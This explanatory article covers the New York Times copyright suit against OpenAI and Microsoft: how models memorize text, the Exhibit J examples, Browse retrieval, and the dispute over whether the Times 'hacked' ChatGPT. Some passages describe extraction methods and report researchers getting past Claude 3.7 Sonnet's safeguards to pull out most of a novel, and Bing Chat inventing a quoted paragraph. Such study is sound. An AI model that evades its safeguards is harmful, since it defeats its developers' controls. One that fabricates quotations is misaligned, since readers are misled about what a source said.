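# New York Times v. OpenAI: the memorization evidence and OpenAI's "hacking" reply

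## The lawsuit, and how a language model comes to repeat its training text

*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* is a copyright lawsuit over the use of newspaper articles to build ChatGPT and related products. The Times filed it on 27 December 2023 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. The defendants are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied the cloud computing for its models. Much of the dispute concerns regurgitation, in which a model outputs text from its training data word for word or nearly so. The Times attached 100 examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 model to its complaint as Exhibit J.

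The two companies describe the run-up to the lawsuit differently. The New York Times says in its *Complaint* (2023) that it objected once it discovered the use of its articles, then spent months trying to negotiate payment. OpenAI says the talks seemed to be going well as late as 19 December, and that it learned of the suit by reading about it in the Times. It also says it had told the newspaper that no single source, including the Times, contributed much to training.

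The case has since grown. In April 2025, a dozen similar suits by publishers and book authors were brought together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Five groups of news publishers now argue together: the Times, the Daily News and its sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET and PCMag. They assert rights in more than 10.8 million articles. About six million of those belong to the Times, dated from 1928 to 2024, according to the trade site PPC Land.

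On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all moved for summary judgment, each asking Stein to decide claims without a trial because the facts that matter are not in dispute. Three days earlier, the US government had issued a statement supporting OpenAI on fair use. The publishers asked the court to give that statement no weight, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). The last briefs were due on 6 November, with oral argument to follow, according to Albanese's *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). On the same day Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. He had not ruled on the motions by 11 November 2026, according to Hendrix.

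### Fair use, and why repeated text matters to it

OpenAI's main defence is fair use, the rule in US law that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh four factors:

- The purpose and character of the use. A court looks more kindly on copying that serves a new end (lawyers call it "transformative") than on copying that serves the original's own purpose.
- The nature of the copied work. Published factual writing gets less protection than fiction.
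- The amount taken, judged against the whole work and against what the purpose required.
- The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Training involves copying whole articles, which looks bad for OpenAI on the third factor. Its defence depends on the public not seeing those copies. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that training distils patterns of language and facts about the world. It also argues that because the models are designed not to display protected text, copying entire articles is reasonable and the models cannot substitute for them. It relies on the 2015 Google Books decision, in which the appeals court whose rulings bind Stein let Google copy entire books because the public could see only snippets.

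OpenAI's fair use argument is weaker if its model reproduces the articles. The purpose starts to look like republication, more of the text reaches the public, and readers have less reason to visit the newspaper. How much this weakens the argument depends on how often it happens and to whom, which is why both sides have spent so much on measuring it.

The publishers could still win if regurgitation is rare. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes their October brief, in which they argue that copying articles to answer readers' questions serves the same purpose as the articles did, and that OpenAI and Microsoft carry the burden of disproving market harm. If Stein accepts that chatbot answers compete with news even when every word is new, the verbatim examples become supporting evidence, but if he doesn't, the publishers' case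 will depend on them much more.

The publishers also make a separate claim over the outputs themselves. A passage of Times prose on a user's screen can infringe copyright even if the training was lawful, and OpenAI accepts in a footnote that a claim about any particular output would need its own analysis. Exact wording matters because copyright doesn't protect facts. Stein has already held that summaries sharing only facts with the publishers' articles are not similar enough to infringe, so a paraphrase is harder to sue over than a copied paragraph. For now the publishers seek judgment on outputs only against Microsoft. They say the question is not ripe against OpenAI until Stein decides whether to sanction the company, PPC Land reports.

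The Times also alleged that the models themselves contain copies of its work. On that theory, an article stored inside a model matters even if no user ever retrieves it. The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that fair use depends on what models ordinarily produce, and that what "determined researchers" can extract with adversarial prompts is mostly irrelevant to fair use. That seems right about market harm, since an article nobody retrieves doesn't replace a sale, but it is less convincing as an answer to whether a copy exists.

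### How training produces memorization

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine the probabilities.

Training begins with the parameters set at random. The training software runs a passage through the model and checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens.

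The penalty does not distinguish between learning English and learning one article by heart. It is about 0.105 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.001 at 0.999, so a more exact prediction always scores better. The rest of the training data usually prevents exact recall. A sentence that occurs once moves the parameters once, and then millions of other passages move them in other directions. The model retains grammar, usage and often-repeated facts because many passages move the parameters in the same direction. Sag describes the influence of a single piece of data as "typically microscopic", which is fair for text that occurs once.

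When a passage occurs many times in the training data, each repetition pushes the model's parameters toward the same sequence of words, and the probability of each successive token climbs toward 1. At that point the model has memorized the passage, meaning that it has stored the text closely enough that it can reproduce it.

The basic measurements of this effect date from 2021 and 2022 and used models far smaller than today's, so the exact numbers are out of date. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in one standard training set. When they removed duplicates before training, their models produced memorized text about a tenth as often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated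 a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often, on average, as a passage that occurred once.

News articles can be duplicated in several ways. Other papers syndicate them, websites copy them, and a web crawler may capture the same page on several visits. OpenAI says it trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and on datasets it built from other websites. According to PPC Land, the publishers say it also obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, licensed for non-commercial use. The same article could therefore appear in several datasets, and removing duplicates within one dataset would not remove a copy in another.

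Developers can produce the same effect on purpose by drawing on some sources more heavily than others. OpenAI published the figures for GPT-3, its 2020 model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues. WebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, held under 4% of the available tokens but made up 22% of the training mix. During training the model went through WebText2 about 2.9 times and Common Crawl 0.44 times, so a page in WebText2 got between six and seven times as much exposure as a page in Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they were accepting a small amount of overfitting (learning the training examples too exactly) in exchange for better data.

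The Times alleges that the defendants gave its content "particular emphasis", while OpenAI says it gathered a broad sweep of text and did not target news. These claims can both be true, because a developer that favours a collection of well-regarded web pages will also favour a large newspaper within it, without singling the newspaper out. OpenAI has not published the corresponding mix for GPT-4, so the size of the effect in the Exhibit J model can only be inferred.

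### What decides whether the text comes out

A model normally needs a prompt, the text it is given to continue or answer, to reproduce a memorized passage. Longer prompts work better because a few common words could begin thousands of documents, while three paragraphs of an article almost certainly come from that article, which makes the article's next words more probable.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) measured this by giving models the start of passages from their training data and checking whether the next 50 tokens matched exactly. A model with six billion parameters completed 33% of the test passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. A model ten times larger completed about 19 percentage points more. The sample deliberately included many heavily repeated passages, so these rates don't apply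 to ordinary text.

The remaining factor is how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. It can draw at random in proportion to them, or it can always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A setting called temperature allows for options between these two. At temperature 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and lower values make the most likely token even more likely. Programmers can change the temperature through the API, the interface for sending prompts directly to a model, but ChatGPT users cannot.

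Small differences in probability compound over a long passage. To reproduce 100 tokens exactly, the model has to pick the right token 100 times in a row, so the chance of reproducing the whole passage is the product of 100 probabilities. If each probability is 0.999, the product is about 0.90. If each is 0.99, the product is about 0.37, and if each is 0.9, it is about 0.000027, or once in 38,000 attempts. The table adds the other two settings, calculated on the simplifying assumption that one other token has all the remaining probability at each step.

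| Probability of each correct token | Whole passage at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | Always the most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 90% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 38,000 | 29% | 100% |

The bottom row matters most for the argument about effort because the same model, with the same stored passage, produces it once in 38,000 attempts under one setting and on the first attempt under another. So needing many attempts does not by itself show that a passage was barely memorized, and an ordinary user might not have seen a passage that a test extracted on the first attempt.

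Researchers have measured memorization this way since 2025. *Measuring Memorization in Language Models via Probabilistic Extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2025) showed that the older test, which makes one greedy attempt per passage, misses text that repeated sampling recovers. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so if a wrong token ranks first early in the passage, every greedy attempt can go wrong at the same point. The paper proposed reporting the probability that a passage appears within a given number of attempts.

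*Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to models whose parameters anyone can download. With access to the parameters, the researchers could compute the probability that a model would produce each passage, without generating it thousands of times. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few famous ones almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel, and an average rate across many works can hide such exceptions.

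Developers train commercial chatbots further, to hold a conversation and refuse some requests, and may also filter their output. This training and filtering can suppress regurgitation while the memorized text stays in the parameters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested these safeguards in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*. After they got around those of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model produced about 96% of the first Harry Potter book nearly verbatim. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took many more attempts to get started and refused to continue after about 4% of the book.

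## What the Times showed: Exhibit J and the Browse examples

The Times showed the court two kinds of copying. In some examples, a model produces an article from its parameters, without looking anything up. In others, a user asks about an article, and ChatGPT or Microsoft's Bing Chat finds it online and repeats the text. This second kind can happen even if the article wasn't in the model's training data.

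### How the Times made Exhibit J

The exhibit's full title is *One Hundred Examples of GPT-4 Memorizing Content from The New York Times*. On the first page, The New York Times (2023) explains that it split each article in two, gave GPT-4 the first part, and set the model's continuation beside the real one, with matching words in red. The prompts contain only article text, with no question or instruction.

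Example 3 is a June 2020 report about Russian bounties for killing coalition troops in Afghanistan. The Times gave GPT-4 the first 21 words, stopping in the middle of a sentence, and GPT-4 returned 178 words. The first 153 match the article exactly. The model then left out the word "that", and the remaining 25 words match too.

A run of 153 words is roughly 200 tokens. A model would need to give each correct token an average probability of about 0.997 to have an even chance of producing the run in one attempt at temperature 1. Chance can't explain a match of that length under any setting, so the example is good evidence that GPT-4 had memorized the passage. It is much weaker evidence of how easily the model reproduces the passage, because that depends on the setting and the number of attempts.

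The first four examples vary a good deal. These word counts are approximate, except for those in the third row.

| Article | Words in prompt | Words in output | Longest identical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's overseas manufacturing (2012) | 235 | 350 | 345 |
| New York taxi loans (2019) | 310 | 235 | 60 |
| Russian bounties (2020) | 21 | 178 | 153 |
| Asian giant hornets (2020) | 215 | 165 | 115 |

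In the taxi example, GPT-4 changed some words, skipped two sentences about the city's income from taxi permits, and then returned to the article's text. In the hornet example, it followed the article closely until it wrote "two dozen" instead of "two and a half miles". That one wrong word led the rest of the output away from the article, and GPT-4 described a meeting of scientists where the article describes a man stepping onto his porch.

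GPT-4 didn't always need a long prompt. In Example 5, about the facial recognition company Clearview AI, a seven-word prompt produced more than 350 words of output, and the first three sentences match the article exactly. These examples were all prominent stories that other websites probably quoted and copied, which would fit the link between repetition and memorization. But the Times chose the examples, so they can't show how prompt length or fame affects the result in general.

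The exhibit's account of its method leaves out a lot:

- Whether the Times used ChatGPT or the API, and which version of GPT-4.
- The temperature and any other sampling settings.
- How many times it ran each prompt, and whether it kept the best result.
- How many articles it tried in all, and how many produced nothing.

All five of the first outputs also stop mid-sentence. The Times doesn't say whether it capped the length of the responses or trimmed them afterwards.

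Without a count of failed attempts, Exhibit J can't show how often regurgitation happens. The Times might have tried 120 articles to get 100 examples, which would mean GPT-4 had memorized much of the newspaper's best-known work, or it might have tried 100,000, which would make the examples rare exceptions. The complaint alleges that the examples represent "a small fraction" of the works GPT-4 had memorized, but only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but has not yet shown.

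Shortly after the filing, the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World tried to repeat the method. *How did the New York Times figure out the glitch in GPT-4* reports that pasting lines from an article into ChatGPT did not make it supply the rest. The blogger took this to mean that OpenAI had removed a "glitch". That is possible, but the exhibit names only the model, not the product, so the method may never have worked in ChatGPT. OpenAI's accusation of hacking came to centre on how the Times got its outputs and whether an ordinary user would ever try such prompts.

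The blog also calculated that the hundred examples could bring at most $15 million, because US law caps statutory damages for wilful infringement at $150,000 per work. The "billions of dollars" that the Times claims would have to come from the millions of articles used in training. Exhibit J supports that claim as evidence of what training did, and the Times still cites it for this purpose in The New York Times (2026), the June 2026 version of its complaint.

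### The conversations in the complaint

The body of the complaint opens its case on memorization with two GPT-4 outputs, one from the taxi series (Example 2 in Exhibit J) and one from the Apple series (Example 1). The Times stresses the work behind the originals, noting that the taxi investigation took 18 months and 600 interviews. It also says that GPT-4 recites large portions of the taxi story "with minimal prompting". Exhibit J shows that the prompt was about 310 words of the article, so it was minimal only in that it contained no instructions.

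The ChatGPT conversations look much more like something a reader might do. In one, a user complains of being "paywalled out" of "Snow Fall", a 2012 feature about an avalanche, and asks for the first paragraph. ChatGPT supplies it. When the user asks for the next paragraph, ChatGPT skips it and gives the one after.

In another example, a user asks what the critic Pete Wells thought of Guy Fieri's restaurant in Times Square. ChatGPT describes the review and adds that its knowledge ends in January 2022 and that it can't see newer information, which suggests that the text came from the model and not from the web. It then gives the opening paragraphs on request. The user asks four times for the next sentence, and each time ChatGPT answers with a passage from the review, but the first two passages come from later in the review than the last two.

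These chats partly answer the objection that only an expert could make a model regurgitate text, because the user asks in plain English. They are less convincing as proof that ChatGPT could substitute for the newspaper. A reader who followed this procedure would have got many of Wells's best lines, but with no way to tell that they were out of order and had gaps between them.

The Times also reports that when a user asked Bing Chat for the sixth paragraph of a well-known article about working at Amazon, Bing Chat made up a paragraph, including quotations. The Times presents this as a separate injury, since readers may blame the newspaper for things it never published. The example also shows that asking for an article piece by piece was an unreliable way around a paywall. The complaint doesn't include a count of how often such requests succeeded, so the chats have the same limitation as Exhibit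 J.

### Browse: fetching instead of remembering

ChatGPT at first could answer only from its training data, which stopped at a fixed date. OpenAI added Browse in early 2023 so that it could look things up. OpenAI describes the process in its September 2026 motion, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A user asks a question, for instance when the Museum of Modern Art opens today.
2. ChatGPT turns the question into a search query, adding details such as the city and the date.
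3. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, returns a list of results, each with a short snippet of text. ChatGPT uses the snippets to judge which pages are relevant.
4. OpenAI's software requests the chosen pages from their websites, and Browse picks out an excerpt from each.
5. The model receives the excerpts and writes an answer, with links to the sources.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and the Times's complaint calls it "grounding". The model can repeat an article's words without having memorized them, because it can copy them from its prompt. Remedies for memorization, such as removing duplicates from the training data, therefore don't prevent this copying. To prevent it, OpenAI has to control what the model fetches or what it does with the excerpts.

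To make the difference plain, the Times chose examples from articles published after April 2023, when the training data for GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, ended. ChatGPT with Browse gave the first paragraph of a May 2023 article about the Hamptons when asked for it, but when asked for the second, it gave a passage from further down. It did much the same with a report on a woman pushed against a subway train. Microsoft's Bing Chat went further and reproduced a long stretch of an October 2023 investigation into what Hamas knew about Israel's military.

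The Times worries that such answers take away the reason to visit its site. Since 2011 it has had a metered paywall, which lets people read a limited amount before subscribing. An ordinary Bing result shows a line or two of an article and a prominent link. The chatbot answers in the complaint show much more of the text and, according to the Times, have no comparable link.

Besides subscriptions, the Times could lose revenue from Wirecutter, its product review site, which earns most of its money from commissions when readers buy through its links. The complaint shows Browse listing all four of Wirecutter's recommended kitchen scales and the reasons for each. A shopper who has read that answer has little need to open the review, and Wirecutter earns nothing if the shopper buys without using its links. Much of this harm would remain even if Browse never copied a sentence. That weakens the copyright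 claim, because the law protects Wirecutter's wording but not the fact that it recommends a particular scale.

OpenAI acknowledged a problem with Browse months before the lawsuit. On 3 July 2023 it disabled the feature, saying it wanted to "do right by content owners" while it fixed the problem. It told users that Browse could occasionally display content in ways the company didn't want, such as by giving the full text of a web page to a user who asked for it. It brought Browse back that September.

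The withdrawal helps both sides a little. The Times can cite it as proof that OpenAI knew its product could reproduce whole articles, and OpenAI as proof that it acted without a court order. It is irrelevant to Exhibit J, because the notice concerned pages that ChatGPT fetched, not text the model had memorized.

### The dispute over fetched pages in 2026

By the time of the summary judgment motions, Browse had become a separate fair use question. OpenAI argues that Browse reads pages only to extract facts and that users don't see the excerpts. It cites *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 case in which an appeals court allowed a company to copy Sega's game code to learn how to make games for Sega's console. OpenAI also says that the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. The answers in the 2023 complaint ran to whole paragraphs, so the limit either didn't exist then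 or was loose enough to allow them.

OpenAI says that it received only a search snippet from Bing, and never requested the page, in over 96% of the cases where the publishers allege that Browse made an infringing copy. If that is right, most of the alleged copying looks like ordinary web search, and it is hard to see how a snippet that no user saw could replace a newspaper. But OpenAI gives this percentage in a footnote without the total number of alleged copies, so the remaining cases could be a few pages or a great many. They would include any case in which Browse opened an article and repeated paragraphs from it.

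As a fallback, OpenAI argues that the publishers gave permission by their conduct. Websites can post a file called robots.txt, which tells automated visitors which pages to stay away from. Each visitor identifies itself by a name, called a user agent, so a site can block one and admit another. OpenAI says it announced Browse's user agent and explained how to block it, and that the publishers knew this and let Browse in anyway. It says the Times waited nearly a year before blocking Browse in robots.txt. In April 2024 the Times also set its servers to refuse Browse's requests outright. The Intercept blocked Browse in January 2024.

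OpenAI argues from this that it had an implied licence, which is permission that a court infers from someone's behaviour when there is no written agreement. Its main precedent is *Field v. Google*, in which a federal court in Nevada held in 2006 that a writer had in effect licensed Google to offer stored copies of his web pages, because he knew how to stop it and chose not to. OpenAI adds that search engines have copied the web on this understanding for decades and that the publishers run their own web scrapers.

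The Times could use its complaint to answer that it did not consent. Every page of its websites carries a copyright notice and a link to terms of service, and the Times says that after ChatGPT and Bing Chat came out, it told OpenAI and Microsoft that the tools infringed its rights. A court would have to infer consent from a missing line in robots.txt despite explicit statements to the contrary. The same-purpose argument in the publishers' October brief also counts against fair use, whether or not anyone blocked the crawler.

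An older case from Stein's court also favours the publishers. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a news monitoring service that sent its clients excerpts from AP stories argued that the lack of a robots.txt block amounted to a licence, and the judge disagreed. OpenAI replies that Meltwater offered no expert evidence on robots.txt, so the judge wrongly assumed that the file must allow or block every kind of crawling at once. OpenAI gives its crawlers separate names for separate uses, so a publisher can refuse one use and accept another.

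That distinction is fair, but it covers only some of the copies. The licence could apply only until a publisher blocked Browse. It also fits poorly with the 96%, where OpenAI says it never contacted the publisher's website. Those snippets came from Bing, so blocking OpenAI's software would not have stopped them, and a publisher's failure to block it is weak evidence that the publisher agreed to them.

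The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, told the court in a brief of 29 October that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not (Rijo, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, 2026). Under this approach, chatbots would have to follow the licence of the site they copy. They would have to credit Wikipedia and keep its material under the same open licence, and they would presumably have to pay a newspaper that licenses its work for money. *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (C-Level, 2026), a report from the business site of the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*, likewise says that Wikimedia wants chatbots to need rights holders' authorization before they reproduce material for users.

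Wikimedia's brief only partly supports the publishers on fetching. The publishers want OpenAI held liable as soon as it acquires a page, whether or not any user sees the text. Wikimedia argues that scraping a page should not count as a "use" under copyright law at all, and that the problem is what the chatbot then does with the page. On that view, the bare Bing snippets would probably no longer be part of the case, and answers that reproduce paragraphs, like those about the Hamptons and the subway attack, would matter most.

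Wikimedia told the court that neither side had explored in depth how retrieval disturbs the flow of information between authors and readers. Rijo doubts this, with some reason, since about nine of the 26 pages in OpenAI's motion alone are about Browse. Wikimedia's articles are free to copy, but it also stands to lose credit and readers when a chatbot answers in its place. But it is asking for a result that neither OpenAI nor the Times would choose. *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI* (Bonk, 2026) reports the foundation's warning that an extreme ruling in either direction could threaten the open web. Hendrix lists the foundation among the outsiders who filed in support of neither party.

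## OpenAI's reply: a rare bug, then a paid hack

OpenAI first answered the lawsuit publicly, in a post called "OpenAI and journalism" on 8 January 2024. It called regurgitation "a rare bug" that it was working to drive to zero. It said that the Times seemed to have manipulated its prompts, and guessed that the newspaper had either told the model to regurgitate or "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts". On 26 February, OpenAI moved to dismiss part of the case. In that motion, OpenAI (2024) accused the Times of having "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and said that Exhibit J had taken "tens of thousands of attempts". In ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, the blogger could not remember another brief that was as hard-hitting from its opening paragraphs.

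OpenAI may have found the number in its own records. According to The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), OpenAI searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples shortly after the Times sued. The public copy redacts the next few lines, so it isn't clear what the search found or whether it came before the February motion.

### What the motion asked for

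OpenAI did not ask Stein to throw out Exhibit J. Nor did it ask him to dismiss the main claim, that it infringed copyright by training its latest models on Times articles. It said it would win that argument later, on fair use. Meanwhile it wanted to get rid of four other things:

- The part of the direct infringement claim that concerned copying more than three years before the lawsuit, such as building the datasets for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Copyright law has a three-year time limit.
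- The claim of contributory infringement, meaning that OpenAI helped its users to infringe.
- The claim that OpenAI stripped out copyright notices and similar information, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids in some circumstances.
- A claim of unfair competition under state law, which OpenAI said federal copyright law overrides.

A judge ruling on such a motion has to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Stein could not have used the motion to decide whether anyone had hacked anything. The Times made this point in its reply of 11 March, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024), which called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false".

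The examples did matter to the contributory infringement claim. OpenAI argued that the Times had generated the only infringing outputs in the complaint, and that a copyright holder who asks for its own articles has authorized the copy. It also argued that it could be liable only if it knew about specific infringements. The Times replied that its claim covered any user who received infringing text, and that OpenAI had plenty of warning. The Times had written to the company in April 2023, and the press had reported that people were using Browse to get around paywalls.

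The Times also used the "bug" defence against OpenAI. OpenAI's motion describes regurgitation as a problem that its researchers "work hard to address", and the Times argued that OpenAI can't have been working on a problem it didn't know about. This seems to show that OpenAI knew regurgitation happened, although it doesn't show that OpenAI knew of any particular user copying any particular article. The Times also quoted a line in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper about large models' "capacity to memorize vast amounts of content". This is weaker evidence, because the passage is about the risk that test questions might leak into the training data and inflate the model's scores.

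### Old articles, copied across the web

In both replies, OpenAI stressed that the articles were old and easy to find elsewhere. It is right about their age, which by its count ranged from two and a half to twelve years when the Times sued. All but the first two examples date from 2020 and 2021. OpenAI called the selection a "strategic decision" to leave out recent news, which is what subscribers are most likely to read.

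A simpler explanation is that the model in Exhibit J had only about six months of newer articles to memorize, if its knowledge limit was roughly the January 2022 date that ChatGPT gave in the Guy Fieri conversation. The age of the articles still helps OpenAI on market harm, since few people subscribe to a newspaper to read three-year-old stories.

OpenAI also said that virtually all of the articles already appeared on multiple public websites. That would help explain why GPT-4 memorized them, as OpenAI accepts in the motion. But a copy on someone else's website doesn't give OpenAI permission to use the article, and OpenAI chose which pages to train on and how thoroughly to remove duplicates. The argument is stronger on whether the model substitutes for the articles, because a reader who wants a widely copied article can find it with an ordinary search and has no reason to extract it from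 a model.

OpenAI applied the same argument to Browse. In one of the complaint's two examples, ChatGPT linked to dnyuz.com. In the other, about the woman pushed against a subway train, the text began with a dateline that is missing from the Times's page but appears in other publications' copies. *The Seattle Times*, for instance, had run the same article. Browse may therefore have retrieved someone else's copy without accessing the Times's website. That weakens the claim that it bypassed the paywall, but the user still received paragraphs of the Times's reporting.

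The publishers allege another source of duplicates, the New York Times Annotated Corpus. OpenAI denied in October 2026 that it had fine-tuned GPT-3 on the corpus, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Fine-tuning is extra training after a model's main round of training, usually on much less text. As PayAuthors summarizes it, the denial is narrower than the accusation, because OpenAI could have obtained the corpus, or used it in the main round or for another model, without fine-tuning GPT-3 on it.

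The dispute has little bearing on Exhibit J. The corpus ends in 2007 and the oldest article in the exhibit is from 2012, so none of the hundred passages can have come from the corpus. The dispute is more relevant to whether OpenAI knowingly ignored the corpus's non-commercial licence.

### The prompts

OpenAI complained that the Times had to "feed the tool" portions of the articles it wanted back. The exhibit shows that this is true, but the portions ranged from seven words to about 310. Neither the "lengthy excerpts" of OpenAI's January post nor the Times's "the first few words or sentences" accurately describes that whole range.

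OpenAI also called the prompts "deceptive", a word that hardly fits prompts containing only the opening of an article. But a programmer who uses the API can also add a system prompt, a standing instruction about how the model should behave. OpenAI noted that the Times had not said whether it used one, and suggested that the Times might have instructed the model to act like a Times reporter and reproduce articles verbatim.

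It was reasonable to ask, because an instruction like that would make the exhibit look less like ordinary use. The exhibit would still show memorization, though, since no instruction can get a model to produce 345 words in exact order from an article it hasn't stored.

OpenAI had a stronger case about the ChatGPT conversations. It noted that the "Snow Fall" conversation had yielded 105 words of an article of more than 16,000. It also accused the Times of taking passages from the Guy Fieri review that ChatGPT had produced out of order and rearranging them, with ellipses, to look like one continuous extract. The Times printed the conversation in its true order just before the rearranged version, so a careful reader could see the change, but the comparison still made ChatGPT look better at reciting the review than it was.

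### Why the number of attempts says little by itself

OpenAI's figure of "tens of thousands of attempts" means little without knowing how the attempts were spread over the articles. The Times gives no number of its own in the part of its opposition that rejects the hacking accusation. If there were 20,000 attempts, a figure chosen only for illustration, and each of the 100 articles was reproduced once, that would be an average of 200 attempts per article.

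| Articles tried | Attempts per article | What 100 successes would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | Every article came out, but only once in 200 attempts |
| 2,000 | 10 | One article in 20 came out within ten attempts |
| 20,000 | 1 | One article in 200 came out, each on the first attempt |

The overall success rate is 0.5% in every row. In the top row, an ordinary user would almost never see one of these passages. In the bottom row, most users would still never see one, but anyone who tried one of the 100 articles would get it on the first attempt. If the 20,000 articles in that row were typical of the six million that the Times is suing over, the model would reproduce about 30,000 of those on the first attempt. They probably weren't typical, since the exhibit is full of prominent stories.

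The meaning of a high count also depends on the model's settings. If the Times set the model always to pick the most likely token, repeating a prompt would have been nearly pointless, so a high count would mean that it had tried many articles, or many different prompts for each. If it let the model choose at random, a high count could reflect repeated tries at the same passages. The count may also include trial runs the Times made while developing its method.

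OpenAI presented the number as evidence that regurgitation is rare. It could equally be a record of how many articles the Times checked.

### The terms of use, and whether this was hacking

OpenAI said the prompts "blatantly violate" its terms of use, citing section 2(c) of the March 2023 version. By its account, that section forbids using its products to infringe others' rights or to "extract data".

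The part about infringement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument, fifteen pages later, that the copyright holder authorized these outputs. If they were authorized, they infringed nobody's rights. "Extract data" better describes what the Times was doing, but the phrase is loose. Everyone who uses the API gets text out of a model, so a court would have to decide where permitted use ends. Even a clear breach would be a matter of contract and wouldn't make the outputs any less genuine.

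Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) noted that OpenAI didn't name the "hired gun" it said the Times had used, or accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. OpenAI did hint at illegality in a footnote to its motion, which quotes the Times's ethics handbook, including the rule that staff may not commit "illegal acts of any sort". The Times's side responded that OpenAI "bizarrely mischaracterizes" simply using its products as hacking.

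The allegation that the Times paid someone has held up better. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) refers to an expert consultant who worked on the exhibit. But parties to large lawsuits routinely hire experts, and paying one to test the other side's product is not improper.

People who work in computer security also often use "hack" more loosely, for any trick that makes a system do what its maker didn't intend, whether or not the trick is illegal. OpenAI meant something like this in January, when it spoke of making its models more resistant to "adversarial attacks". This meaning fits what Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues did in 2026, when they had to get around a chatbot's safeguards before it would reproduce a novel. It fits Exhibit J less well, at least on what the Times has disclosed, because the Times's method was essentially the standard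 test that Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues used in 2022.

### A defect, an attack or normal behaviour?

In its motion, OpenAI blames both a defect and an attacker, saying that the Times succeeded by "targeting and exploiting a bug". The two explanations are compatible, since most computer attacks exploit some flaw, but they make different people responsible. Whoever wrote the prompts decided when the text would come out, but it was in the model because of how OpenAI had trained it.

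The word "bug" is also debatable. OpenAI calls memorization a "rare failure of the learning process", but a model that repeats a passage it has seen many times is doing what its training rewarded. OpenAI's own motion compares a model completing a familiar passage to an American who hears "I pledge allegiance" and might carry on with the rest of the pledge. This comparison undercuts both the "bug" and the "hacking" descriptions, because the American has not malfunctioned and the person who spoke the first three words has not hacked them.

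OpenAI could answer that a product can misbehave even when its parts work as built. It designed ChatGPT to answer questions, not to republish newspapers, and by that standard regurgitation is a fault. OpenAI has also treated it as a fault by introducing a filter to block regurgitation of protected books and news. Judge Wang's March 2026 order required the company to hand over 88 million records of outputs from before that filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

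Whether the bug is "rare" depends on what one counts. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim cases in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but a model with a low rate in conversations could still have memorized many articles that nobody asks for.

OpenAI also has a defence that doesn't depend on hacking. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), filed in support of neither party, makes the argument about ordinary outputs. On this argument, Exhibit J would count for little even if the Times had broken no rule, because few people paste half an article into the API to get the other half. This is a better defence than the one OpenAI led with in February 2024.

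The Times told the court that it had to look for its articles in the model's output only because OpenAI does not disclose what it trains on. This is a good answer, because a publisher that suspects its articles are in a model, but has no access to the training data, can do little from outside except prompt the model and check the output.

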